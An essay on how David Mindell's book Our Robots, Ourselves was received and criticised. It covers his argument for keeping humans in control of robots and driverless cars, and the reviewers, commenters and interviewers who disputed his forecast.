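# Reception and criticism of David Mindell's Our Robots, Ourselves

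## What the book argues and what its evidence is

*Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) is a book by David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about what robots do in practice and how people work with them. Most of it concerns the deep ocean, the high atmosphere, war zones and space, where people cannot easily go or survive. Engineers have used robots and automation in these places for decades, and Mindell argues that people stayed closely involved with the machines that proved useful. He expected the same of cars, and thought Google was making a mistake by working toward a car with no steering wheel, as it was at the time.

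Mindell knew many of these machines first-hand. In 1988, straight out of college, he joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution as a junior engineer, and he later took part in more than thirty ocean expeditions. He is also a pilot, with more than 1,000 hours of flying time according to MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015). He helped build full-size autonomous aircraft with the company Aurora Flight Sciences, and he founded Humatics to apply the lessons of that work to the rest of robotics. The author biography for *Our Robots, Ourselves* gives the company's aim as making autonomy "transparent, safe, and trustworthy", which is close to how Mindell describes the automation he wants other engineers to build. He therefore had a stake in the argument as well as expertise, which matters a little because the book's case rests on examples he chose, some of them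 from his own projects.

### The three myths

The first chapter names three beliefs about robots that Mindell calls myths. The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from machines with people aboard, to machines that people operate from a distance, to machines that need nobody. Mindell cites as a believer the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were pushing humans "out of the loop". A human in the loop can direct, correct or stop a machine while it works. Mindell once believed in the sequence too. In a talk at Google in late 2015, he recalled that everyone at Woods Hole was convinced of it in his early years there. Instead, the distinctions between the three kinds of machine blurred. Some newer undersea vehicles switch between remote and autonomous operation, and Alvin, the institution's three-person submarine, received software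 first designed for uncrewed vehicles.

The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell compares it to the way people first imagined the railroad, as an iron horse. Trains were very poor substitutes for horses, and they proved their value when people found entirely new uses for them. He argues that automation rarely just mechanizes a task, but tends to make it more complex and often adds to the workload or shifts it to someone else.

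Mindell also describes a myth of full autonomy, which matters most for cars. A fully autonomous machine would do its whole task without human direction while it operates. Mindell thinks nobody has fielded such a machine, and that it would be "a useless machine" if anybody did. He finds that every robot that seems to act alone has a "wrapper of human control", meaning the people who set it up, direct it, watch it and retrieve it.

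The book opens with the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Three Remus 6000 robots looked for the wreck two miles down, with no cable to the ship, holding their own course and height above the seabed. People decided where the robots would search and interpreted what they found. On the ship, a team of twelve engineers worked twelve-hour shifts. Each time a robot surfaced, they took about forty-five minutes to download its sonar data and another half hour to process it, then sent the robot down again with fresh batteries and a new search plan. After five days of seeing only rock and smooth seabed, they noticed a cluster of fragments on their screens. They reprogrammed the robots to go back with cameras, and the photographs showed the airliner.

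### Apollo 11 and the perfect five

Mindell's alternative to full autonomy grew out of his previous book, *Digital Apollo*, a history of the computers that took astronauts to the moon. He says the engineers who started on the Apollo computer pictured an interface with two buttons, one for going to the moon and one for going home, but ended up with a rich set of instruments and controls.

In the popular version of the 1969 landing, Neil Armstrong saw a crater ahead, turned off the computer and landed by hand. Mindell found that this is wrong. Until the last stage the computer was flying the lander in a highly automated targeting mode, and Armstrong could move the landing point across the surface rather as one moves a cursor on a screen. To avoid the crater he switched to a less automatic mode. His right hand now set the tilt of the craft, which the computer then held steady, and a switch at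 his left hand set the rate of descent. Every command still passed through the software. Pilots call this arrangement fly-by-wire, and Mindell considers it not so far from how they fly an Airbus today. (He is not always so careful about it himself. A passage from the book's conclusion, which he read aloud in the same Google talk, has Armstrong "turning off the automation".)

Mindell compares Apollo with Soviet spacecraft of the time, which ran on analog computers and left their crews little to decide. Apollo had a general-purpose digital computer so advanced that for a couple of years it consumed 60 percent of the integrated circuits made in the United States. Yet Apollo was less automated, because NASA used the better computer to give astronauts finer control. In an October 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Mindell said that the Soviet craft were more automated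 mainly because their technology was less advanced. If he is right, the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced. This is a good counterexample, but it doesn't establish a general rule, because the two space programs differed in more than their computers, and other engineers might use a powerful computer to remove the pilot.

Mindell calls what Apollo achieved a "perfect five". The number comes from a scale associated with Thomas Sheridan, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering, on which 1 is fully manual and 10 is fully automatic. The scale originated in undersea research. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including the case where a person supervises a machine that does part of the job by itself. Mindell's five is a system whose level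 of automation a person can raise or lower by switching functions on and off to suit the situation. He thinks this is harder to build than a ten.

One of Mindell's examples is a cargo helicopter he worked on with Aurora for the U.S. Navy's research office. It could find its own landing place with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, and bring in supplies without risking a pilot. When the team described it to marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, the marines were horrified at the thought of a ten-ton aircraft bearing down on them at 100 knots. So the engineers gave the marine on the ground a few commands, such as abort, circle or pick another landing zone, and about a minute to use them. The Navy wanted someone with fifteen minutes of training to be able to manage this, so the difficulty was making the helicopter's behavior simple enough for a non-pilot to predict,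 however complicated its algorithms were.

The car industry uses a different scale, whose numbers are easily confused with Sheridan's. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. Level 5 is full driving automation, so it is close to Sheridan's ten. At Level 4, a car can drive without a human driver, but only in set places and conditions. The level depends on the roles that the design gives the person and the system, both in driving and in taking over when something fails. It applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. The definitions do not cover the programmers, who are prominent in Mindell's account. SAE International also meant its levels to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", whereas Mindell's five is a goal.

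### The sea, the air, the battlefield and Mars

*Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an excerpt from the book, describes Jason, the undersea robot Mindell knew best. Jason was about the size of a Volkswagen and hung from a ship on a fiber-optic cable. Mindell admits there was "very little resembling autonomy" about it. It depended on a computer aboard the ship even to hold a constant depth. A pilot, an engineer and a navigator ran it from a darkened control room, with a chief scientist behind them and often ten or twenty other people looking on. In 1997 Mindell saw an ancient shipwreck in the Mediterranean through the window of a Navy submarine, then surveyed it with Jason. One archaeologist on the ship said the robot had done in four hours what had taken seven years at the last site he excavated. Mindell argues that this was a new kind of archaeology, and that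 it still needed a room full of people.

Later engineers at the laboratory tried to make its vehicles more autonomous. James Kinsey, who arrived about twenty years after Mindell, planned vehicles that would detect faint traces of the plumes from hot springs on the seabed and follow them to their source. He came to doubt the idea because whatever he programmed into a vehicle was an assumption about the ocean that might not hold in a new place. And when a vehicle suddenly headed southwest, the people on the ship could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or was working as programmed. This is some of the better evidence in the book, because Kinsey wanted more autonomy and had practical reasons for doubting it.

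The central aviation case is again Air France 447, this time the crash itself. Ice clogged the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed, and the computers stopped flying and handed control to two surprised pilots, at night and at high altitude. The plane was straight and level at this handover, but about a minute later the pilots lost control, and more than two hundred people died. Mindell points to the pilots' lack of recent practice at hand flying, but also to the programmers, who could have written the software to keep the plane flying without airspeed data. He prefers displays that lay a guidance cue over the pilot's view of the runway, which some airlines have adopted in place of automatic landing. With these, the pilot flies every landing by the same procedure with the computer's help. The space shuttle also had an automatic landing system, which Mindell says no crew ever used.

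The rest of Mindell's evidence comes from military drones and Mars rovers. The crew of a Predator, an armed Air Force drone, may sit thousands of miles from the aircraft and watch a single farmhouse for hours. Mindell reports that these operators suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as pilots who fly in person. A signal can take twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. The rovers have some autonomous features, but people on Earth still do all the geology.

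Jason and the Predator are good evidence that people can work, and feel present, through a distant machine, but poor evidence that a machine could not manage alone, since their builders never set out to eliminate the operator. Apollo, the shuttle, Kinsey's vehicles and the helicopter are stronger evidence because their engineers could have achieved autonomy but chose to limit it. Mindell generalizes from all the cases that as robots move out of the laboratory and toward places where lives and money are at stake, "we tend to add more human approvals and interventions".

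### From submarines to cars

Mindell extends his argument to cars by analogy with extreme environments. People adopted robots early in those environments because they had no other way to work there, so there are decades of experience to learn from. Mindell writes that the forces at work on a flight deck are "not fundamentally different" from those in an automobile, only more concentrated and easier to see. Because cars also put lives at stake, he reasons that they should follow the same path, toward a driver who manages a good deal of automation. He imagines autonomy as a cloud hanging over a neighborhood, with the car driving in and out of it. The car might keep its own lane on a highway, and the driver would do more in snow that obscures its sensors.

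Google had taken the opposite approach. According to the roboticist Ken Goldberg's review in *Nature*, the company decided that the least reliable part of its cars was the human trying to take over, and removed the steering wheel. Mindell acknowledged the problem. Ian Hathaway's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2016) lists the difficulties the book finds with sharing control: attention drifts, manual skills fade, and people come to trust the automation too much. But Mindell thought engineers could probably solve these problems, hard as they were, and that Google had replaced them with worse ones. As MIT News summarized his argument, a driverless car must identify every nearby object correctly, carry perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches.

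The analogy is weakest for driving. A crash like Air France 447 is as much a reason to abolish handovers as to improve them. Most drivers, unlike most of the people in Mindell's cases, are not trained professionals, and they have less time to react. Mindell told his Google audience that he can fly long distances with his hands crossed because little changes quickly, whereas on the road something could run out in front of him at any moment.

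### Description, prediction and recommendation

Mindell makes a descriptive claim, a prediction and a recommendation. The descriptive claim is that people remain somewhere in every useful system. "We can always find the wrapper of human control", he writes. He predicts that the cars people actually use will keep a person in charge. He told IEEE Spectrum, "I think you'll see fully autonomous vehicles in niche applications", and gave Disney World, college campuses, military bases and senior citizen centers as examples. His recommendation, from the same interview, is that researchers "should be working on a 'perfect five'".

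Mindell's description is very hard to refute because he counts designers and programmers as people "still present inside" a machine, perhaps years after they wrote its code. Even a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat fits that description. For the same reason, the description gives little support to his prediction that a driver will stay in charge on ordinary streets. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, and the record of driverless cars since 2015 bears on it directly. His recommendation could still be right if the prediction fails, since an industry can succeed with a design that is worse for the people who use it.

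Mindell does not always keep the three separate. The book describes the myth of full autonomy as the idea that robots "can" operate entirely on their own, but when he read the passage aloud at Google, he said "should". When IEEE Spectrum asked whether he thought the future he hoped for was also the likely one, he said, "I'm hoping the likely future is the one I'm arguing for".

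## What reviewers said

Reviewers liked *Our Robots, Ourselves* mostly because Mindell, an engineer with long experience of robots, thought the fears common in 2015 that robots would take most jobs or escape human control were misplaced. Few reviewers asked whether a history of submarines and spacecraft could support a forecast about cars.

### Ken Goldberg in *Nature*

Goldberg, a professor of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, was well placed to judge the book's technical claims. His review appeared on October 15, 2015, two days after the book came out, and covered two other books as well. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by the New York Times reporter John Markoff, is a history of the rivalry between artificial intelligence and "intelligence amplification", which means using computers to extend what people can do. *Rise of the Robots*, by the software entrepreneur Martin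 Ford, warns that AI and robots are about to eliminate most jobs. Goldberg approved of Markoff and Mindell, who both concluded that the hard part is designing interfaces that keep people in the loop. He had little good to say about Ford. (Goldberg had a leaning of his own here, since he directed a research program at Berkeley called the People and Robots Initiative.)

Goldberg was skeptical of robot superiority partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for robots, and the reverse. A robot can do precise spot welding but can't reliably clear a dinner table. Goldberg attributed this mostly to friction, collisions and contact, which make the path of a coffee mug pushed across a table much harder to calculate than the path of a comet. This is a good reason to doubt that robot waiters are coming soon, but a weaker reason to doubt driverless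 cars, because they mainly have to avoid contact.

Goldberg also retold a scene from Mindell's undersea chapter. In 1977 the oceanographer Robert Ballard and the microbiologist Holger Jannasch went down in a submersible and came across a field of vents on the sea floor. Ballard was looking out of the window when he noticed that Jannasch had his back to it and was watching the camera's picture on a television. Jannasch explained that the view was "better here". Ballard realized that scientists could watch in comfort from the surface. Yet many oceanographers kept insisting that they had to dive in person, although robotic submarines were more agile, could explore for longer and did not need expensive certification after every modification.

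The story supports Mindell's view that people can work well through a distant machine. But it also shows the experts who mistrusted the robots clinging to a role they no longer needed. Goldberg thought all three books pointed to human psychology as the great obstacle to robot superiority. If he was right, that obstacle, unlike a technical limit, could shrink as people get used to the machines.

Goldberg criticized Ford for repeatedly extrapolating from Moore's law, the rule that computing power grows exponentially, to conclude that AI was on the brink of a vast acceleration. He called the evidence "extremely sketchy". Most of it came from the popular press, and Ford had got one piece by talking to a start-up's head of marketing. Goldberg argued that the success of computer chips had raised expectations of progress too far, because growth curves inevitably flatten. He also rejected the assumption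 that the amount of work is fixed, since new technology creates jobs too.

Goldberg was right that a trend in chips does not show when a robot will be able to do a particular job. But chips can still improve a great deal before that trend flattens. Mindell was also extrapolating when he told MIT News that "there are 40 years' worth of examples", meaning examples of people staying involved with their machines. Goldberg did not ask how long that trend would last. On cars, Goldberg reported only that Mindell explained why Google's approach was a mistake.

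Goldberg ended by recalling the "AI winters", when enthusiasm gave way to disappointment and research money dried up. He found the latest expectations "similarly exaggerated" and worried that alarmist writing would hasten the next slump. No slump followed, and deep learning, which he had mentioned as a source of surprising advances, drove a decade of rapid progress. In place of the singularity, the feared point at which machines surpass people, he proposed "multiplicity", his name for diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines on difficult problems. This fits Mindell's picture, although most of Mindell's cases involve a small trained crew and one or a few machines, whereas Goldberg was thinking of crowds and cloud computing.

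### Newspapers, trade magazines and blogs

The newspaper comments quoted by MIT News were warm and general. Richard Waters wrote in the Financial Times that Mindell brought "an altogether refreshing perspective" to a field that can get lost in speculation. In the Washington Post, Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, thought Mindell had clearly shown that the efforts of people and robots can be "complementary and inextricably entangled". Wallach's comment summarizes Mindell's descriptive claim very well, but leaves open whether a car needs a driver.

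Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews, trade magazines that booksellers and librarians use to choose stock, were just as favorable to *Our Robots, Ourselves*. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called it a "savvy insider's account" and a corrective to "ominous hype", and singled out the astronauts' repairs of the Hubble telescope as the example behind Mindell's hopeful conclusion. The reviewer raised no doubts and did not mention driverless cars. The Kirkus reviewer called the book "a lucid counterbalance" to the menacing robots of science fiction, and complained only that general readers would want more accounts in the words of people who had worked with the machines. Science fiction is easier to argue against than the engineers at Google, who were Mindell's more serious opponents.

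Ian Hathaway, who described himself as a non-technologist, called Mindell's claims about the Google car highly controversial and wrote, "I lack the expertise to assess the validity of such statements". He thought Mindell's track record was a reason to take the claims seriously. He also admitted that he perhaps liked the book because it "reconfirmed some of my priors" about the limits of automation.

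Interweave Consulting's blog review, *'Our Robots, Ourselves' by David Mindell* (2016), responds to someone's objection that nothing in principle prevents full autonomy, and that specialists stay in the loop only because it has not yet been cost-effective to automate them. The reviewer thought this missed the point "spectacularly", because people give every system its tasks, monitor it and use its results, so there will always be an interface between human and machine. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a passenger who types a destination into a driverless car is also using an interface.

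The same reviewer made a better argument about where autonomy works. Guided missiles and mines can operate alone because their surroundings are largely predictable and their users accept the consequences of failure. Roads have snow, construction, crashes, detours and many people whose behavior is only loosely constrained. The reviewer thought no foreseeable AI could cope with these conditions, because it would need the common sense and conversational ability of an adult human. The reviewer's advice on driverless cars was "don't hold your breath". This is a bolder claim than Mindell's and easier to test, because a car that handled ordinary streets without anything like adult common sense would disprove it.

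Some admirers took a simpler message from the book than the one Mindell wrote. In *Book Review*, an undated blog post, Adrian Josele Quional accepts that Mindell has refuted all three myths, and does not discuss driverless cars. His favorite chapter is the one on space, which he remembers as emphasizing that Armstrong landed on the moon manually "rather than relying on automated systems". Mindell argued nearly the opposite, that Armstrong landed through the computer. Mindell's "perfect five" depends on that difference, and a reader who misses it is left with a story about a human beating a machine.

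### The book in an MIT classroom

William Bonvillian, who taught innovation policy at MIT, used Mindell's work in a 2017 lecture, for which students had watched a video of Mindell rather than read the book. Bonvillian opened with a strong statement of the thesis: "Autonomy really is a myth and will be so." He compared Mindell to J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who imagined people and computers in a symbiosis when others feared that computers would replace human thinkers. Bonvillian expected Mindell to be right about robots, as Licklider had been about computers.

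Bonvillian added evidence about how long driverless cars would take. Lidar worked badly on wet and snowy surfaces, and he said this was why Google tested in sunny California while Uber struggled in Pittsburgh. Ground-penetrating radar could get around the problem, but added about $70,000 to the cost of each car. He also described a talk by Gill Pratt and John Leonard, who were leading Toyota's work on driverless cars. Leonard showed a video of himself driving his children to school. Every morning he had to turn left across fast traffic into a bumper-to-bumper lane, which he did by rolling down his window and making eye contact with a sympathetic-looking driver. Leonard said he could not write the algorithm for that turn, and Bonvillian reported it as at least a ten-year problem.

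A problem that takes ten years to solve does not make autonomy a myth. Bonvillian acknowledged that costs fall, and Pratt said that people overestimate what will happen in five years and underestimate what will happen in fifty. Bonvillian had softened the thesis considerably by the end of his introduction, where he said of cars that "time will tell" and allowed that all of this could change as technology advanced.

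He also repeated an example he attributed to Mindell, that a chess master working with a computer always beats a master or a computer alone. Such pairs had done well in tournaments in the mid-2000s, but by 2017 chess programs had become so strong that it was doubtful whether the human partner still added anything. A student named Sanam then pointed out that even if robots complement people, they may increase demand for workers skilled in using them and reduce it for everybody else.

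### Readers who thought the evidence was old

Amateur reviewers did raise the pace objection in writing. On Goodreads, about two-thirds of the 226 ratings for *Our Robots, Ourselves* are four or five stars. These readers chose to post and few give credentials, so their opinions are poor evidence of what experts thought. Still, some of their arguments are better than any in the professional reviews.

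In August 2016 a reader called Siying praised Mindell's account of how people and machines interact, but found most of the cases "quite old" and the robots in them apparently "pre-scripted". Siying wanted more on machine learning, in which a system learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This criticism bears on Mindell's central argument. Kinsey's first worry about autonomous undersea vehicles was the assumptions he had to program into them, and his second was telling a malfunction from a plan. A system that learns from millions of examples depends less on what one engineer thought of in advance. But it can still fail in a place unlike its examples, and its behavior may be even harder to explain, so machine learning weakens Kinsey's first worry more than his second.

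Another reader, Eliot, wrote in 2018 that Mindell did not acknowledge enough that "we are increasingly moving towards autonomy". Jeff Wilsbacher thought Mindell, who describes the crash of Air France 447 at length, was asking whether automation was perfect when he should have asked whether it was an improvement. Wilsbacher wanted a comparison with flying before automation, and cited a clear fall in airline accidents since 1972. That is a fair criticism of how the book uses a single crash, but the accident figures don't show that planes would be safer without pilots, since they come from planes that had both pilots and automation.

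A fourth reader, Tim, noted in November 2015 that the book came out at about the same time as the first public test version of Tesla's Autopilot, which Mindell never mentions. Tim summarized Mindell's view that city driving involves too many personal interactions for a computer to succeed, and added, "We'll see..."

### The endorsements

Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and those for *Our Robots, Ourselves* are stronger in tone than most of its reviews. The economist David Autor wrote that the book would enlighten those who prophesy that robots "will soon make us redundant". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thanked Mindell for bringing "scholarship and sanity" to a debate that had gone off into "magic la-la land". MIT's page for the book quotes Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, calling it "required reading".

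All three had made their careers at MIT, and Turkle belonged to the same program as Mindell. They were well qualified to judge the book, but they were not a cross-section of opinion. Brooks, for one, remained doubtful about the timetable for driverless cars. When the investor Kai-Fu Lee later offered to eat a million Tesla robotaxis if that many were on the road in 2020, Brooks said he would happily join him. Still, Brooks wrote that he was enthusiastic about the long term.

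### Robin Hanson and the missing reply

The economist Robin Hanson discussed the book's reception in *Missing Engagement*, a late December 2015 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had looked over dozens of reviews from the book's first 75 days and found "no thoughtful response from the other side". He wrote that nobody who expected rapid automation had even outlined why Mindell's arguments failed to persuade them. Hanson, himself a skeptic about rapid automation, thought Mindell's expertise and detailed history deserved a reply.

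One explanation Hanson considered for the other side's silence was that they knew Mindell's arguments were solid and preferred to ignore them. There is little evidence for this, since they would also have been silent if they had not read the book or did not think it worth their time. His second explanation was that they did not believe the past was any guide to the future of automation. He had met people who thought this way, and Siying's complaint about old, scripted robots is a moderate version of this view. But they could have said so in one paragraph of a review, so this explains why they were unpersuaded better than why they were silent.

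Hanson found it more plausible that subjects like this usually have no debate, only sides that market their views separately, as companies advertise without mentioning a rival's product. The burden of answering an opponent falls on one person, while everybody shares the benefit. He thought this was also true of academics, except when they deal with a narrow circle of prestigious colleagues in their own discipline. The following year Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, and Melba Kurman published *Driverless*, which argues that recent advances in software and robotics will speed up the arrival of autonomous vehicles, according to Columbia Magazine. An opposing case made in a separate book roughly fits Hanson's explanation, though one book is weak evidence.

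Another, simpler possibility is that Mindell and the people Hanson had in mind were answering different questions. Hanson placed the book in a debate about how fast automation would displace jobs over the next decade or so. Someone who expects rapid job losses can accept that every robot has a wrapper of human control, as long as that control requires fewer people than the robot replaces. That person might enjoy Mindell's history of Apollo and find nothing in it to dispute.

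The praise shows that informed readers found the history credible and the book well written. It is weak evidence for the forecast about cars, because most who praised the book either did not examine that forecast or already agreed with it. A review by someone who expected driverless cars and looked hard for a flaw in the forecast without finding one would have been much stronger evidence.

There was disagreement during Hanson's 75 days, but mostly in arguments about news coverage of the book. *Why Self-Driving Cars Should Never Be Fully Autonomous*, an October 2015 discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, drew 397 comments. *Google's vision of self-driving cars is wrong, says MIT professor* (2015), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, drew 68, including one from a reader of a short CNET article who felt it was "divorced from reality". Under Hanson's own post, one commenter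 asked where the dozens of reviews were, and another suggested that companies such as Uber had valuations to protect.

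## What interviewers and critics asked, and how Mindell replied

Hanson found no serious reply to Mindell in the reviews, but Mindell faced objections in person that autumn. Some of the best came from the audience at Google, whose cars he was criticizing. The economist Russ Roberts questioned him for an hour in EconTalk's *David Mindell on Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). Readers also argued with him online, though many knew the book only from an interview or a news story. When Guarino, in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, asked how people had responded, Mindell said that he hadn't really received a strong case, supported by evidence, for full autonomy. He seemed to want one, adding "Bring it on."

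### Whether driverless cars would save lives

Roberts suggested that Google, Tesla and to some extent Uber were betting on cars that would save many lives without ever being perfect. Mindell replied that "there's no evidence that we're going to save lives yet", though there might be later. In an excerpt that a commenter posted on Overcoming Bias, he accepted that human error causes a large share of road deaths. But he said we know much less about ordinary driving, in which people cope when a traffic light fails or somebody has knocked over a stop sign. He told IEEE Spectrum that it would be "crazy" to give up these small corrections, which are easy to overlook because they don't obviously prevent accidents. WBUR's *Why The Future Of Driverless Cars Is Not So Driverless* (2015) summarized his whole case as a claim that people are better at correcting mistakes than they realize.

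Mindell was right that nobody can subtract the deaths caused by human error and assume that a computer will cause none of its own. But the death rate already reflects the small corrections that drivers make, and it would be higher if they were worse at making them. A fair comparison of crashes per mile would therefore settle most of the question of whether driverless cars are safer, without a study of how drivers cope with a fallen stop sign. The comparison could still miss the help that a clumsy driverless car gets from the human drivers around it.

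The commenter who copied out the exchange called Mindell's reply "pretty silly". More than 30,000 people died on American roads each year, over 10,000 of them because somebody drove under the influence, which a computer would not do. The commenter thought Mindell would have to show that driverless cars would cause at least as many deaths as they prevented. It is odd to put the burden of proof on Mindell, since the companies were the ones proposing a change. Mindell asked IEEE Spectrum, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?", and as of 2015 nobody had.

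One Slashdot user tried to compare the safety of Google's cars with that of human drivers, but mistook trips for miles. Americans had about 5.5 million traffic accidents in 2010 and, according to another user, made a billion car trips a day. That works out to one accident every 66,000 trips, which the first user took to be 66,000 miles. Google had reported 11 accidents in 1.7 million miles, or one every 154,000, so its cars looked about twice as good as people. If the average trip is only five miles long, however, people drove more than 300,000 miles per accident and did about twice as well as Google's cars. Even then, the figures available in 2015 could not show which was safer, because Google counted minor bumps that ordinary drivers often don't report, and its test drivers did some of the driving.

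Critics had a stronger objection to Mindell's standard. He told Roberts that with Google's approach "you have to solve the problem 100% perfectly". A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that driverless cars only had to be "good enough". If full autonomy cut annual motor vehicle deaths in the United States from 32,719, the 2013 total, to 100, the commenter argued, everybody should want the cars even though they were imperfect. The figure of 100 is hypothetical, but the principle is sound. A Slashdot user compared the situation to running from a bear, where you only need to be faster than the other person.

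Mindell's remark makes more sense as a claim about what happens when the car meets something it can't handle and no human is available to help. He told Guarino that a car needs some human control if it doesn't work perfectly all the time, or doesn't work in every place and every kind of weather. These are separate problems. A company can deal with places and weather by running its cars only where and when they work, which is what Level 4 means. When a car fails, it can often slow down and stop, whereas an aircraft can't stop in midair. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, who was otherwise sympathetic to Mindell, thought this lack of a "safe failure mode" was the only reason airliners still needed pilots.

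Mindell gave a better answer at Google, where an audience member wanted a red stop button for everybody else's car. Mindell said that engineers could build a car that won't hit anything without making it fully autonomous, and that his own Volvo would already brake to avoid hitting the car in front. So the critics should have compared driverless cars not only with existing drivers but also with drivers who have good automatic help. Such help would reduce the number of lives that only full autonomy could save, though probably not to zero, because a drunk driver with automatic braking could still crash. Nobody in these exchanges had figures for that comparison.

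### Handing control back to a person

The first question after the Google talk was about Air France 447. The questioner accepted that automatic safety systems reduce accidents overall, but worried about the catastrophic failures when they stop working. The questioner asked how a pilot could keep track of the situation until the autopilot disengaged.

Besides the software and the pilots' lack of practice, Mindell blamed the airliner's displays and controls, which he thought companies had designed partly "to shift liability". He also said the flying was hard. In the thin air at high altitude there is little margin between flying too slowly and too fast, and the autopilot normally does this flying. Every beginner learns not to pull the stick back in a stall, yet one pilot pulled it back while the other pushed it forward. Mindell concluded that engineers who wanted a perfect five should concentrate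 on improving handovers, and that they could learn from examples in other industries.

Another questioner pointed out that highly trained pilots have trouble taking over, and asked whether drivers would do worse. Mindell agreed that skills fade without practice. But he said that once software sits between the controls and the wheels, designers can decide what the manual skill should be. A driver might use two joysticks near the waist, as the astronauts did in the lunar module. That would help a driver who has forgotten how to steer, but not one who isn't looking at the road. Diablevert, a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion that bukvich had started, wrote that the car would have "a Potemkin steering wheel", doubting that a driver could notice a warning, take the controls and avoid a crash above about 20 miles an hour.

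Mindell made this problem harder for himself. He told the Google audience that the person should stay "deeply involved", but also that a car should let its driver text, though not sleep in the trunk. A driver who is texting will be slow to take over. Even the two pilots flying Air France 447, who were awake and in their seats, lost control within about a minute.

Google gave up on partial automation after testing it with its own employees. According to *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published by the Google car project that later became Waymo, the company recruited employees from outside the project in the fall of 2012 to try its Lexus cars on their commutes. The volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by themselves, then settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. Chris Urmson, who led the project, explained on the podcast 99% Invisible that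 a steering wheel creates "an implicit expectation" that the person will do something. Urmson was glad to have a pilot on a plane, so he could accept Mindell's evidence about aviation and still reject his conclusion about cars. On the same program, Nadine Sarter, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argued against removing the human from flight.

Tesla released Autopilot, which steered on the highway while the driver remained responsible, the same week the book came out. Mindell told the Google audience that companies shouldn't test unfinished software on customers "going down the highway at 90 miles an hour". He thought this was a problem with how Tesla had tested and released the software, not with its approach to automation. But Autopilot kept a driver in charge, as he recommended, so its troubles were at least as relevant to his approach as to Google's. In Knowledge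 at Wharton's *John Paul MacDuffie on the Tesla crash and the future of driverless cars*, MacDuffie described a "big debate" in the car industry about whether to skip the stage at which the car drives but a person must be ready to take over at any time.

One questioner asked what the car should do if the driver reacts badly to a handover, for example by swerving into danger. At some point the machine would have to decide not to trust the person. Mindell replied that engineers had asked the same thing about the Apollo computer and the Airbus. If the computer overrules the driver, he said, the judgment of what is dangerous moves to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". He admitted that those people are probably rested and have more time and more combined brain power, but said the driver, "however drunk, or tired, or silly", can see things they couldn't foresee. He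 described the choice as a judgment call. This position was more modest than the one he took elsewhere, because it allows that the group's judgment should sometimes override the driver's.

### Whether the past is a guide

Mindell based his case for keeping a driver on how past systems had turned out, and many of his critics thought that evidence was out of date. At Google, someone asked whether the perfect five would still apply in 20 years or was only a step on the way to autonomy. Mindell replied that his argument was empirical. For 50 years, he said, systems that put lives at stake had ended up with people involved. He said someone in 1960 would have thought a computer with a 10-megahertz clock and three megabytes of memory was plenty for full autonomy. Computers had since done "all kinds of amazing things", but people still intervened in all of these systems. He added that he "could be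 proven wrong".

This answers the simplest form of the pace objection fairly well. A commenter on Overcoming Bias expected driverless cars to improve "at 'Moore's Law' rates" while people stayed the same. The commenter estimated that a $1,000 computer would do a million billion calculations a second in about eight years and close to a thousand times more a decade after that, and that human control would make no sense by then. The MetaFilter commenter newdaddy likewise thought it was "a matter of patience only". But computers had already improved enormously since Apollo without replacing the people in the cockpit. Something besides computing power was keeping people there, and the commenters didn't say what it was or why it would go away.

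A Slashdot user put the objection better. Mindell had told MIT News that full automation was "a loser of an approach" in other fields, based on 40 years of examples. The user asked how many of those years had included today's sensors, computers and AI. Full autonomy, the user suggested, might turn out like commercial fusion power, which never seems to arrive, or like speech recognition, which people had thought was a few years away for decades, "until suddenly it was here". The first 40 years would look much the same in either case, so we can't tell from Mindell's examples which kind of problem driving is. His point about 1960 doesn't help, because computers also got faster for decades without being able to take dictation.

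There was some evidence of quick progress at the time. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015* reprinted a report that Google's cars had handed control to their test drivers seven times less often in the last quarter of 2015 than in a similar period of 2014. The figure came from Google's own report to the state of California, and it also depends on where Google chose to test its cars. Still, how often a car needs human help is a better measure of progress than the speed of a computer chip.

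Other Slashdot users thought Mindell had picked his examples selectively. One pointed out that Vancouver's SkyTrain and many airport trains run on autopilot, and another mentioned welding robots. Mindell had told IEEE Spectrum that his book had 30 to 40 examples and that human judgment tempered the autonomy "in every one". SkyTrain carries passengers without a driver, which suggests that his rule has exceptions even when lives are at stake. But it runs on its own track, so it fits his expectation that full autonomy would work where conditions are well controlled. It therefore challenges his general claim about robots more than his forecast about city streets.

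### Machine learning

Some commenters also objected that the newest cars were a different kind of machine. One on Overcoming Bias told Mindell that he sounded like someone with a background in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write the rules by hand. The commenter asked for arguments that applied to modern systems that learn. On bukvich's thread, gold-in-green added that machine learning had "only gotten big in the last few years" and was already central to how driverless cars recognized objects. Gold-in-green also argued that Google could collect huge amounts of data from real roads, which was impossible in the deep sea, and that when something went wrong, its engineers could fix the software and take the car out again on the local street.

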